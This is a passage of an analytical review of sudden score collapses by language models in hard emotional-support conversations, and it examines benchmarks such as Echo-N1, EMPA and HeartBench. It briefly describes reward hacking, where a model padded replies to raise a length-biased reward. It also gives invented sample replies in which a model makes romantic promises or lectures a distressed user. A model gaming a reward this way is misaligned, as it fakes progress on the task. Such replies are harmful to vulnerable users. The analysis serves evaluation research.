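# Cliff-like performance drops of language models in hard social conversations

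## What a cliff-like drop is and how social conversation is scored

A cliff-like drop is a sudden collapse in a language model's score on a few hard conversations when the model handles most others well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the phrase in *Echo-N1* to describe their own model, a chatbot for emotional companionship. They reported that it had learned general strategies of empathy, but that these could still fail in "certain extremely complex or specially designed cases". They argued that the leading models were better than theirs in these cases, but not in peak performance in routine conversations.

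The scores behind this claim come from simulated conversations rather than from people in distress. One language model plays the person who needs help, the model under test talks to it, and another model grades the conversation. Each of these models can lower a score, so their roles need explaining before we discuss the drops.

### How a conversation becomes a number

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases that developers use to compare models. Each case consists of a situation, a user with a personality and needs, and a way of scoring what the model does. A run is one complete attempt by a model at one case.

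*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind, with 90 scenarios and 40 characters. In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80, the seller wants to get $90, and neither can see the other's goal. The benchmark matches each scenario with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks, and cuts each conversation off at 20 turns.

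Unlike bargaining, supportive conversation doesn't end in a price that can be scored, and its cases depend more on what the user leaves unsaid. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the user in each of its 100 cases a personality, a backstory, an open goal and a hidden intention. One user only wants to vent, while another wants help with a moral dilemma without having their character judged. The same sensible advice can succeed with the second user and fail with the first.

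The simplest way to run a case is with a fixed history, where the testers supply the conversation up to some point and the model writes only the next reply. The Echo-N1 team first tested models this way, with human annotators writing 15 rounds of dialogue for each case and the models answering the sixteenth. Every model responds to the same words, so the comparison is clean, as *One Battle After Another* (2025), a paper on testing over many turns, acknowledges. A fixed history can also put a model in a situation it would rarely reach on its own. In the system card for GPT-5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI described very long conversations that its testers had seeded with bad behaviour from older models to approximate a worst case.

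A fixed history cannot show how a model's own replies affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose a model misreads a user in the second turn and offers advice when the user wanted company. A real person might become curt, the model might respond with more advice, and by the tenth turn the conversation might be beyond repair. Or the model might change course and recover. Neither can happen with a fixed history, because the user's next line is already written. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the company behind Echo-N1, argues for live testing on the grounds that replies that each look supportive can add up to a conversation that drifts away from what the particular user needs.

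A partly scripted test fixes the user's lines in advance and lets the model answer each one. The scripted user cannot react to the model's replies, and *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated users, criticises the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow. The Echo-N1 team stopped relying only on fixed histories partly because they noticed that models could use the given context, such as fifteen rounds of careful human dialogue, as a cue and reply in the same style.

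A live test replaces the script with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person from a description and responds to whatever the tested model writes. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that developers often do not check whether the resulting dialogues resemble real ones. In EMPA the description is a persona card with stable traits, a summary of the user's life and the memories that bear on the present crisis. The card also sets a threshold for how receptive the user is, so that the user does not cheer up at the first kind word. Both EMPA and the live Echo-N1 test add a director, another model that steers the conversation from behind the scenes. In the Echo-N1 test the director can bring up a critical memory halfway through or instruct the simulated user to become more defensive.

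OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes live tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with simulated users who are realistic but adversarial. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final reply, but the live tests grade every message it sends, so they can catch problems that emerge only over a long exchange. OpenAI also used the live tests for the later GPT-5.5 Instant.

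In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, the simulated user scores the conversation. After every turn it updates a number for its own emotional state, and the last number is the score for the case. SOTOPIA and EMPA use a separate judge, a language model that reads the conversation and scores it. SOTOPIA's judge, GPT-4, rated seven things, including whether a character reached its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. A judge can also give one overall verdict, but Zhang, Zhan and colleagues warn that such a verdict is influenced by the judge's own taste in style and gives too much credit for fluent writing. They prefer a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge answers each criterion separately and cites evidence, and a fixed rule determines how much each answer counts toward the score.

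After all this the testers usually take the average over the cases, and that number goes on the leaderboard.

### What an average hides

Here is an invented benchmark with ten cases, in order of difficulty, and three models. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Scores, easiest case to hardest | Average | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 70 in all ten | 70.0 | 70 | 70 |
| Cliff | 90 in the first eight, then 2 and 2 | 72.4 | 90 | 2 |
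| Slope | 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50 | 72.5 | 95 | 50 |

The three models have nearly the same average score, with the cliff model 2.4 points above the level one. The cliff model also has a higher ceiling, which is the level a model reaches in the cases that suit it best. But the level model has a higher floor, which is the level a model keeps in its worst cases. A user who brings the ninth problem to the cliff model gets almost no help, while the level model gives them its usual decent conversation. The average scores don't show this difference.

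A model's tail is the small share of cases in which it scores lowest. If the tail is the worst fifth, it has two cases here, with an average score of 70 for the level model, 52.5 for the slope model and 2 for the cliff model. Two models may have quite different cases in their tails. A hard set, by contrast, is a group of cases that the makers of a benchmark set apart because they are difficult, and it is the same for every model.

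Suppose the cliff model's two bad scores fell on the third and seventh cases instead, with 90s on either side. The average, ceiling and floor would stay the same, but the curve would have two valleys, which are sharp low points at single cases. Difficulty alone could not explain them, since the model does well on harder cases. More likely, those two cases contain something that defeats its usual approach, such as a user who takes every suggestion as an insult. Both patterns count as cliff-like drops because the score falls much further than the rise in difficulty would suggest.

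### Cliffs, slopes and noise

That definition depends heavily on the word "expect". On a slope, each step up in difficulty lowers the score by about the same amount, as with the slope model, which loses five points per case. A cliff is a break in the curve of score against difficulty. The cliff model loses nothing over eight cases and then drops 88 points in a single step.

Drawing such a curve requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of the scores. Otherwise a hard case is just one in which models fail, and the curve explains nothing. The Echo-N1 team measured difficulty by estimating, before any conversation began, how far each simulated user was from emotional balance. Across their full collection of more than 500 user profiles, this deficit averaged 32.32, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4.52. They called a case extreme if its deficit was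 more than one standard deviation above the average, meaning above 36.84. Of the 30 cases in the test, 5 were extreme, 11 hard, 10 medium and 4 easy.

However, the plots in which the team saw cliff-like drops don't use this measure, but order the cases by number. Zhang, Sun and colleagues took higher numbers to imply more complex cases, which is only loosely true, since in their table of results an extreme case is third and an easy one is twenty-first. Such a plot can show valleys, but whether a valley is also a cliff depends on how difficult the case is compared with its neighbours. A low score on an extreme case between two medium ones might fit a steep but regular decline in scores as difficulty rises.

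A low average on a hard set also doesn't show whether a drop is cliff-like. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations, has a separate rubric for each conversation and a variant called Hard. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.4 on the whole benchmark and 40.1% on Hard. That gap could come from a model that does somewhat worse on every hard case or from one that does fine on most of them and fails badly on the rest.

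A low score can also be noise, meaning that a second run would not repeat it. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for the conversing models, to vary their replies, and to 0 for the judge, to keep its grades steady. Small differences grow during a live conversation, because a chance wording in the third message changes what the simulated user answers in the fourth, and the two runs diverge from there.

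Running a case several times would show whether a collapse was a one-off. Suppose the cliff model attempts its ninth case five times. Scores of 2, 88, 91, 85 and 90 would mean the collapse was bad luck, while scores of 2, 5, 0, 3 and 4 would mean the model cannot handle that case. The Echo-N1 report gives only one outcome for each model in each case, so a reader cannot tell which pattern is behind any of the low scores. A model that collapses in one run out of five still fails some users. That is a real fault, but it is a different fault from being unable to handle a certain kind of user, and it probably needs a different repair.

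Small tests can also miss a failure altogether. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Simulations* that safety evaluations of mental health chatbots rely mainly on small, simulated test sets whose relation to real usage is unknown. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of showing a failure, a test of 30 conversations has a 74% chance of missing it.

### Generalisation and stability

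The two sets of five scores above also show the difference between generalisation and stability across runs, which are often confused in discussions of these drops. Generalisation is how well a model performs on kinds of cases unlike those its developers trained or tuned it on. Stability across runs is how little its score varies when it attempts the same case again. A model that fails every time with users who reject comfort is perfectly stable across runs but generalises badly. If a model handles every kind of user equally well but botches one conversation in five at random, it generalises well but is unstable across runs.

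"Stability" can also refer to consistency from case to case, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues measure when they compare the standard deviations of different models over their 30 cases. Both poor generalisation and noise can reduce this consistency. Their "process stability" index instead measures how smoothly a single conversation goes: what share of the turns helped the user, how well the replies matched the user's needs, and how often the model lectured or seemed indifferent. A model could score well on this index in 28 of the 30 cases and still do terribly in its worst case.

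Cliff-like drops may occur because training teaches a model habits of empathy that work in ordinary cases but don't carry over to extreme ones. Another possible explanation is that hard conversations require abilities that easy ones don't test, so a good score on easy conversations isn't evidence of how a model will do on hard ones. The test itself may also cause much of the drop through its simulated user, its judge and its rules for success.

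## First view: trained empathy fails to carry over to extreme cases

Zhang, Sun and colleagues made Echo-N1 by training Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, to be a better companion. The model failed every case in their live test before the training and succeeded in about half afterwards. They attribute the remaining cliff-like drops to a failure of generalisation.

How convincing this is depends on how the team defined success in the test. Their definition is unusual and uses ideas from physics.

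### From a user's needs to a score

The user mainly needs understanding in ten of the 30 test cases, emotional comfort in another ten, and encouragement to act in the remaining ten. The cases cover six areas of life, including career, health and personal values. Half of the users have a high empathy threshold, so they are hard to win over. Each conversation lasts 12 to 45 turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply.

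Three other language models run the conversation. The actor plays the user and is given the user's situation but not the scoring criteria, which makes it harder for the actor to raise the tested model's score. The director steers the conversation using the full plot and the running score. The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also ranked first.

The scoring method, first called the Empathy Physics Model and later the Empathy Potential Model, represents a user's distress as a distance from emotional balance in a space with three axes. The cognitive axis measures how well the user feels understood and can make sense of the problem. The affective axis measures how much the user feels that somebody has recognised and accepted their emotions, and the proactive axis measures how able they feel to act. Emotional balance is zero on all three axes, and a user in distress starts below zero.

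To find the starting point, the judge reads the user's description before the conversation and rates nine features of it from 0 to 3. A fixed key, published in Zhang, Zhan and colleagues' follow-up paper EMPA, converts these ratings into negative numbers. Deeply buried feelings subtract up to 12 points on the affective axis, while intense feelings subtract at most 6, because a model can't soothe feelings the user won't reveal. The worst possible start is −21 on the cognitive axis and −27 on each of the other two. The team sorted the cases from easy to extreme by their deficit, which is the straight-line distance from the starting point to zero.

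At regular intervals, the judge rates the latest replies on each axis, scoring progress and harm separately. Competent support earns 1 point and an exceptional insight earns 3. A hollow or lecturing reply loses 2 points. A serious misjudgement loses 4 points on the cognitive axis and 5 on the others, so it takes five competent replies to make up for one on the emotional axis. The three totals form a vector, which has a length and a direction.

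What matters is how much of this arrow points the way the user needs to go. If P is the user's current position and v is the arrow, the useful part of the reply is

ΔE = v · (−P / ‖P‖)

Here ‖P‖ is the user's distance from balance, and the dot means multiplying the two arrows axis by axis and adding the results. The team calls ΔE "effective energy".

A hypothetical user starts at −8 on the cognitive axis, −24 on the affective axis and −12 on the proactive axis. The distance from balance is 28, and the ideal direction is (2/7, 6/7, 3/7), which is mostly affective. A reply that acknowledges how the user feels earns 1 affective point, which gives 6/7, or about 0.86, of energy. A brilliant new way of looking at the problem earns 3 cognitive points but gives the same energy, since 3 × 2/7 is also 6/7. If that reply also dismisses the user's feelings and loses 2 affective points, its energy is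 −0.86, and the conversation moves away from balance.

A case counts as a success when

(average cos θ > a, or final ‖P‖ < d) and total energy > e

where a, d and e are fixed thresholds and θ is the angle between a reply's arrow and the ideal direction. The cosine is 1 for a reply that goes exactly the right way, 0 for one that misses the point and negative for one that makes things worse. A model can therefore succeed either by bringing the user close to balance or by consistently pushing in the right direction. The second route exists because a deeply traumatised user may not recover within 45 turns however good the support is. The energy requirement applies on both routes, to stop a model from passing by luck or by listening passively.

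The team also computes a finer score, called EPM-Q, from nine measures. Outcome measures (40% of the total) cover how far the user got and how much support the model gave in total. Efficiency measures (20%) cover how much each turn achieved and how direct the path was. Stability measures (40%) cover how smoothly a single conversation went. On several measures, 100 is a benchmark that the team calculated from the user's starting deficit rather than a maximum, so a model can score higher.

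### Echo-N1's results and its valleys

According to the report's text, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of the 30 cases (46.7%), although its case-by-case table adds up to 17. The base model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in none. Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial role-playing model from ByteDance, succeeded in 13.3%. The team believes it is more than six times as large as Echo-N1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the base model, completed nearly all of the cases.

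| Model | EPM-Q | Outcome | Stability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.73 | 102.30 | 89.70 | 69.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.58 | 101.65 | 81.49 | 81.63 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.20 | 99.04 | 81.29 | 70.34 |
| Echo-N1 | 72.57 | 94.48 | 69.65 | 34.59 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 30.24 | 27.44 | 38.49 | 19.36 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 14.77 | 4.37 | 19.58 | 25.94 |

Echo-N1's gain over the base model is very large. The base model's conversations went wrong in the same way almost every time, mixing indifference with lecturing and leaving users worse off on every axis. Echo-N1 reversed this decline in many cases with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

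When Zhang, Sun and colleagues plot each measure case by case, Echo-N1's scores for alignment (the average cosine) and distance improvement (how far the user moved towards balance) are mostly good but fall sharply in particular cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also fluctuate, but within a higher range. The team reports that Echo-N1's standard deviations on such measures are typically 50% to 100% larger than those of the leading models. They conclude that Echo-N1 trails those models in its worst performance rather than its best.

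Scores from a second method also appear uneven. Four language models read each whole conversation together with the user's profile and rated how natural, well-timed and meaningful it was, out of 100. Echo-N1 averaged 75, close to Kimi K2's 78, but its standard deviation was 6.6, while those of the three leaders ranged from 1.65 to 3.18. This suggests that the low points don't come only from the vector arithmetic. Because the panel rated the same conversations, it doesn't show that they would recur in a second run.

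So there is a floor problem, but the claim that there is no ceiling problem is much weaker. The team writes that Echo-N1's averages for energy and for energy per turn are already very close to the top tier. However, the team's own results table shows a large gap in energy per turn, with an index of 35.65 for Echo-N1 and between 65.5 and 88.3 for the three leaders.

The conversation lengths also indicate that Echo-N1 is behind in ordinary conversation, although failures in extreme cases are certainly part of the gap. In the cases that the table marks as successes for Echo-N1, it needed about 27 turns on average. Qwen3-235B, a leading model that also succeeded in all of these cases, needed about 16. Echo-N1 also failed one of the four easy cases, which Doubao completed.

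### What the combined scores conceal

Echo-N1 seems to be among the leaders on one measure, the outcome index. It scores 94.48, only about 8 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its team takes this as proof that the model's training is extremely effective at achieving good final results.

The index is the mean of three measures. Echo-N1 scored 69.76 for distance improvement, 68.08 for total energy and 145.61 for net score. It was well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first two, where Gemini scored 92.59 and 90.1. The net score alone raises Echo-N1's average, and it was the highest of any model in the test.

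The net score adds up all the points a model earns on all three axes over the whole conversation, whether or not the user needed them, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the user was helped. It has no upper limit and grows with the number of turns. Suppose a model earned one cognitive point in each of 45 turns with the invented user above. Its net score would be 134, even though this user needed only 8 cognitive points and got no closer to emotional comfort. Its energy index would be zero.

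Echo-N1's conversations averaged about 32 turns, against 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 for Qwen3-235B. So its record net score is probably due in part to the same slowness that lowers its efficiency index. If we cap the net score at 100, Echo-N1's outcome index falls to 79.3 and Gemini's to 94.2, which roughly doubles the gap between them to 15 points.

Another problem is that the report describes cliff-like drops and calls Echo-N1's robustness in complex situations significantly insufficient, but its averages over groups of cases suggest otherwise. To see how the models cope with pressure, the team divides the cases by the user's main need and then into routine and challenging ones. It reports that, on these averages, Echo-N1 "does not collapse" under challenging conditions and keeps extremely high scores. It says much the same about defensive users, those with a high empathy threshold.

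Both descriptions can be true of the same scores because the groups average only five cases each (thirty cases in six groups). If four cases score 110 and the fifth scores 10, the group still averages 90, which looks strong even though the user in the fifth case got almost nothing. A group average can show that a model usually copes with challenging cases, but it can't rule out a collapse in one of them, which the team would have to do to support its statement that Echo-N1 doesn't collapse.

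The team's assessments of emotional support also seem to be in tension. Based on charts of group averages, it praises Echo-N1's resilience in difficult affective cases. But when it plots each conversation's path through the three-axis space, it finds a severe affective weakness. Echo-N1 usually made progress on the cognitive axis by analysing the problem and offering new perspectives, but most of its conversations stayed negative on the affective axis. The team suspects this is the main reason the model's conversations are slow and unstable, because the model tries to clarify the issue before the user feels accepted.

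This is the most specific account that Zhang, Sun and colleagues give of what goes wrong, and it fits the scoring well. In the invented example, an analysis that ignored the user's feelings moved the conversation backwards, however clever it was. The account also explains how a habit present in every conversation could produce valleys in only some of them. A habit of analysing problems works with a user who mostly wants to understand one, but it can cause harm turn after turn with a user who mostly wants comfort and distrusts easy answers.

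Like Echo-N1, Qwen3-235B had a sharp drop in performance. Almost all of its conversations went straight towards balance, but one swung wildly, with stretches of lecturing and abrupt changes in the user's emotional state. The team calls this a black swan and warns that such a failure may be severe because the model is otherwise powerful. Qwen3-235B failed only one case in the results table, an extreme one about health that ran to the limit of 45 turns, so this was almost certainly the conversation that swung wildly. Kimi K2 and Echo-N1 failed this case too, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed it in 22 turns.

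That single conversation is a problem for any ranking based on averages. Qwen3-235B had the best success record in the test and an EPM-Q score barely a point below the top, but it also produced what may have been the most erratic conversation of any leading model. The conversation is equally a problem for any explanation based only on Echo-N1's training, which Qwen3-235B didn't have.

### What the training rewarded

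Echo-N1's training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example conversations. Some came from pairs of annotators who chatted with each other over four or five days, and others from language models whose output people corrected. Role-play dominated this material, and companionship made up only 4.45% of it. After this stage, the model did worse than before on the team's private tests of empathy and basic conversational skill.

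The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a reward signal strengthens the tendencies behind the good ones. Because empathy has no correct answer to check a reply against, the team trained a separate model, an empathy judge, to provide the reward. The judge inferred from the conversation what kind of person the user was, then decided which of two replies suited that person better. For each training example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a middling reference reply, rated 3 out of 5. Echo-N1 earned a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its reply to the reference, and 0 otherwise. A second reward encouraged it to sound human.

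The team had good reasons for this design. When a model gave each reply a continuous score instead, longer replies scored higher, and Echo-N1 wrote more and more until it hit the length limit. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. Comparing replies with a fixed reference delayed the problem, and so did all-or-nothing rewards.

But the empathy reward did not penalize Echo-N1's worst mistakes more than its small ones. A reply that fell slightly short of the reference earned nothing, and so did one that insulted a grieving user. The live test, by contrast, deducts 5 points for a serious emotional blunder and none for a reply that merely repeats what the user said. We should expect a model trained this way to become better than average more reliably than it learns to avoid serious mistakes.

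A more basic mismatch is that the training never included a live conversation. Each example gave Echo-N1 a prepared history and ended after one reply, so nothing it wrote affected a later turn. It couldn't learn that advice offered too early makes the user defensive three turns later, or how to win back somebody it had just annoyed. The live test depends heavily on both, and the director can order more resistance when the conversation is going too smoothly.

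Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call their method "pseudo multi-turn" and want to replace it with training in a simulated environment, where a reward could reflect the whole conversation. They describe this as future work and not as a finding about the valleys, so linking the limitation to the valleys is an inference, though a natural one. If a model has only practised single replies, we would expect it to do best in conversations where each sensible reply helps and worst where early mistakes accumulate.

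Some of the team's other results support the inference. On prepared histories, the format it had trained on, Echo-N1 beat its base model in 79.9% of comparisons and Doubao in 95.5%. The empathy judge that supplied the reward signal was also less reliable on unfamiliar replies. It identified the better reply in 93.3% of tests when the material resembled its training data, but in only 69% when Kimi K2 had written the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 92% on the Kimi K2 replies. A model can hardly learn to handle unusual situations from a judge that is unreliable on them. This test supports the inference only indirectly, because it varied who wrote the replies and not how extreme the users were.

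Other results fit this view less well. Echo-N1 won only 38% of its comparisons with Kimi K2 on prepared histories, so it trailed a leading model even without live conversation. Training on single replies may have left weaknesses, but much of it clearly carried over to live conversation, since Echo-N1 went from no successes there to around half.

The training may also have weakened the model's ability to keep track of a long conversation. One of the private tests measures how well a model recalls earlier parts of a conversation, keeps track of time and remembers who said what. The base model scored 45.45. The score fell to 29.09 after the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 34.55. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.7. A model that loses track of what the user said twenty turns ago will struggle in a 45-turn conversation, whatever it has learned about empathy. If this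 happened in the failed cases, the cause was memory loss rather than a failure of empathy to generalise.

The obvious way to separate these explanations is to train a similar model on whole conversations and see whether the valleys disappear. *Can AI Achieve Higher-Quality Empathy?*, a secondary account on besthub.dev, reports something similar with a training method called MAPO, which rewards each reply both for its immediate effect and for how the rest of the conversation goes. In the EMPA test environment, MAPO reportedly did better than GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, and brought a model of Echo-N1's size level with Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's EPM-Q score in EMPA is 85.1, about 12 points above Echo-N1's. This is at most limited support for the training explanation, because besthub.dev reports overall performance, and a higher average doesn't show that the worst cases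 improved.

### Whether the drops recur in EMPA

In March 2026 the team published a larger comparison, EMPA. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues say it covers 14 models, but its leaderboard has 16 rows. Claude 4.6 Opus came first with an EPM-Q score of 107.2, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 99.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro with 97.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the earlier test, came fourth.

EMPA isn't a new replication of the Echo-N1 results. All five models that appear in both papers have the same scores to the first decimal place, so the team seems to have carried them over. The 30 cases have the same mix of difficulty and are almost certainly the same cases. EMPA can show whether other models have similar trouble, but not whether Echo-N1's performance would drop in the same places again, because Echo-N1 is missing from the leaderboard.

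The test is also less extreme than the main text suggests. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues write that hard and extreme cases make up 86.7% of the set, but their appendix lists 11 hard and 5 extreme cases out of 30, or 53.3%. The 86.7% figure is right only if we include the ten medium cases, as the Echo-N1 report did.

EMPA adds some evidence that the scores measure what they should. In one experiment, the team kept the wording of 251 replies that had suited their users but changed the user descriptions so that what each user had needed most became a low priority. The score should fall, and it did in 72.5% of the pairs. The average fall was 1.22 points of energy, but the median was only 0.17, so a minority of large falls accounts for most of the effect. In another experiment, the team replaced 98 replies with gushing sympathy, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. This lowered the score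 in 81.6% of the pairs, by 4.36 points on average. Scores from a simpler version, with the same rubric but without the geometry, barely changed in either experiment.

These experiments show that the scoring usually detects when a reply doesn't fit the user, but not that real people would agree with the scores. The team ran a small pilot in which annotators studied a user's profile and then rated the replies as if they were that person. The annotators disagreed substantially, especially when the user had an extreme personality or an unfamiliar life, such as that of an elite climber, so the team decided not to treat their ratings as the truth. That is understandable, but it means the scores have the least human support for the users who matter most here.

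With these limits in mind, the drops seem to recur in some form. When the user mainly needed emotional support, the top three models scored above 100 in both routine and challenging cases, but Kimi K2 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored roughly 15 to 25 points lower in challenging cases than in routine ones. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues believe that these two models can produce the standard scripts of empathy but start pushing the user to act before the user feels heard. This resembles the team's earlier finding in Echo-N1.

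Every model did worst on challenging cases in which the user needed encouragement to act. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell markedly, and the models ranked ninth and below dropped steeply. But GPT-5.2 Pro and Qwen 3 scored higher on challenging cognitive cases than on routine ones. The team guesses that the two models overcomplicate simple problems.

All the models had trouble with defensive users, who are designed to reject generic comfort. A phrase such as "I understand how you feel" can lower a model's score with them. Among defensive users who mainly needed emotional support, Claude 4.6 Opus scored above 105 and the next two models above 95. The rest scored below 90, and Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 scored more than 20 points lower than they did with receptive users. Scores were lowest with defensive users who needed encouragement to act, and the bottom five models scored near zero with them.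 Scores dropped least with defensive users who wanted help understanding their problem.

The team calls one tier of models "Capability Cliff", but the name refers mainly to a gap in the ranking between DeepSeek V3, in ninth place with 78.4, and Seed 1.6, in tenth with 43.1. The models in this tier also lose most of their competence when the cases become challenging, which is closer to what this report means by a cliff, a drop within one model.

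Group averages can't show whether the better models decline gradually or collapse on single cases. In a group of five cases, a 20-point fall in the average could come from either. The best evidence for single collapses is a chart of every model's score on every case, in which the team found unexpected low scores even among the top models. These were concentrated in a few cases, most often those about values and beliefs. So Echo-N1 isn't the only model with isolated low scores. The low scores also don't closely match difficulty, because the area of life a case concerns seems to matter too.

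A low score in EMPA doesn't always mean that a conversation went badly wrong. Seed 2.0 rarely did anything harmful, but it kept soothing the user without making progress until the turns ran out. Its outcome index was as high as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, but it came sixth because it was so inefficient. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, tended to leave users worse off than before. Both kinds of conversation can count as failures, though a user would probably find Seed 2.0's tedious and Llama's upsetting.

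General models such as Kimi K2 have similar drops, which is evidence against the version of the first view that blames only Echo-N1's narrow training. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues suggest a broader cause that fits this pattern better. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies, which may favour replies that feel helpful at once over those that help in the long run. If so, Echo-N1 has a severe form of a common weakness. This explanation is plausible, but EMPA doesn't test it, because the team compared finished models without varying their training. Nor does the explanation account for why Claude 4.6 Opus, which also learned from preferences, did so well with the users with whom the other models failed.

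## Second view: hard conversations need abilities that easy ones do not test

Suppose a user writes, "I missed the deadline again. I ruin everything I touch." A sympathetic reply that agrees with the second sentence makes things worse, so the model has to disagree with it without dismissing the user's disappointment. A chat about a tiring week at work never requires this, so a high score in such chats is no evidence that the model can do it.

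On the second view, a score drops sharply when a conversation first requires an ability that the model lacks, whereas on the first view the model has the ability but can't apply it to unfamiliar cases. Developers might fix a failure to generalise with more varied practice, but they have to teach a missing ability from the start.

If the second view is right, scores in hard conversations should drop sharply for some abilities but stay about the same for others. The ranking of models should also change, because the model that does best in easy conversations may lack abilities that hard ones require. If hard conversations only required more of the same ability, every model would score lower but the ranking would stay roughly the same.

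### HeartBench and its hard set

*HeartBench* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports results relevant to both predictions. The team, mainly from the Chinese company Ant Group, built 296 cases in Chinese from counselling dialogues, web text and stories in books. The most common subject is personal growth (110 cases) and the least common is intimate relationships (30). In each case the model reads a prepared conversation of up to nine turns and writes one reply, so this is a fixed-history test.

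The judge checks the reply against yes-or-no criteria for that case, such as whether the reply explicitly accepts the user's feeling of guilt. The 2,818 criteria, nine to ten per case, cover 15 abilities in five groups: personality, emotion, sociality, morality and motivation. More than 20 experts in psychology and anthropology helped set the standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria from those standards, judged the replies and scored highest on the hard set. The team discarded any criterion that all of its trial models met.

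A formula turns the points that a reply earns in each group into a score:

score = ln(points − minimum + 1) / ln(maximum − minimum + 1)

The logarithm makes each point add less than the one before, so a model gains little by piling up comforting phrases. If a case offers seven points for emotion and the minimum is zero, the first point brings the score to 33 out of 100, while the seventh adds only 6. Losses are also largest at low scores, so a reply that loses its only point drops from 33 to 0.

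The hard set has 84 cases, which the team picked because leading models kept doing badly on them. These cases typically contain a misleading surface cue, mixed emotions or an ethical trade-off. The 13 models averaged 59.94 on the normal cases and 43.49 on the hard set. The paper reports this as a 37.8% decline, but that figure divides the 16.45-point difference by the lower score. Relative to the normal-case score, the decline is 27.4%.

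Liu, Tu and colleagues call the result a "difficulty precipice", but as with HealthBench Hard, an average can't show a precipice. The result does bear on the first view. The models lost 16 points even though they wrote only a single reply to a prepared history, so no early mistake could spoil a later turn. Lack of practice in live conversation can't explain that drop, although it seemed a natural cause of Echo-N1's valleys.

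The ranking also changed. Qwen3-235B had the best average on the normal cases, 67, but came fifth on the hard set, where its Morality score was 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the hard set, with 86 for Morality and the best Curiosity score, though this was only 49. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reportedly fell from second place to eighth. Ling-1T and Qwen3-30B, a much smaller relative of Qwen3-235B, held up well because they avoided very bad failures.

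If Qwen3-235B's Morality score of 0 is a plain average, the model must have scored 0 in every hard case that tested Morality, because scores can't go below zero. How much this means depends on the number of such cases, which may be small in a set of 84.

The paper describes Claude as keeping its top rank on the hard set, but also calls Qwen3-235B the champion of the normal set. These statements are consistent only if Claude's earlier top rank comes from the whole benchmark.

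A more serious problem is that a footnote calls GPT-5 and Gemini 3 "speculative models" and describes them as placeholders "based on expected performance trajectories". Taken literally, this means their scores are guesses. But the rest of the paper treats the scores as measurements, and it even lists a dated version of GPT-5 and describes the style of its replies. The paper alone doesn't establish whether the scores are real, so Gemini's fall shouldn't count as evidence until somebody reproduces it. The drop in the average is more reliable, because even if the two doubtful models had lost 40 points each, the other eleven would still have lost about 12 on average.

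Qwen3-235B's results partly support the second view. Its Morality score fits the view well, since a model could lead in routine cases without being able to handle an ethical conflict. But its emotion scores also fell significantly on the hard set, even though it excelled at warmth and at reacting to feelings across the benchmark. An ability that the easy cases did test seems not to have carried over, which is what the first view predicts.

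A defender of the second view could answer that reading mixed emotions is a different ability from reading simple ones, and perhaps it is. But the view explains nothing if we invent a new ability for every failure, because no result could then prove it wrong.

### Five ways of failing

To avoid that problem, we need abilities that we can describe before a model fails. The best candidates come from mistakes that researchers have found in many models. The exchanges below are invented.

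The first mistake is agreeing to a request without asking why the user made it. A user writes, "Promise you'll be my girlfriend forever, then I won't need anybody else." The model answers, "I promise. I'm yours, always." Liu, Tu and colleagues found that models often accepted such roles without exploring the user's loneliness. A better reply would stay friendly, decline to make the promise and ask what has been happening with the other people in the user's life.

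Models also give advice before the user has explained the problem. A user says, "My sister and I haven't spoken since March," and the model lists five steps for rebuilding trust. But the user may have broken off contact for a good reason and now be dreading a family wedding. One question would have revealed this. HeartBench scores the ability to ask such questions as Curiosity, and nearly all the models did badly at it.

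Humour causes trouble because the literal meaning of a joke can be the opposite of what the user feels. For example, a user writes, "Great news, I've been promoted to unpaid therapist for my entire family," and the model replies, "Congratulations on your promotion! Your hard work has paid off."

A lecture can do harm even when everything in it is true. A user confesses, "I shouted at my son this morning and I feel sick about it." The model replies, "You should apologise tonight. You must learn to manage your anger, because shouting can harm a child's development." The user already knew this, which is why they feel sick, and now they feel judged as well.

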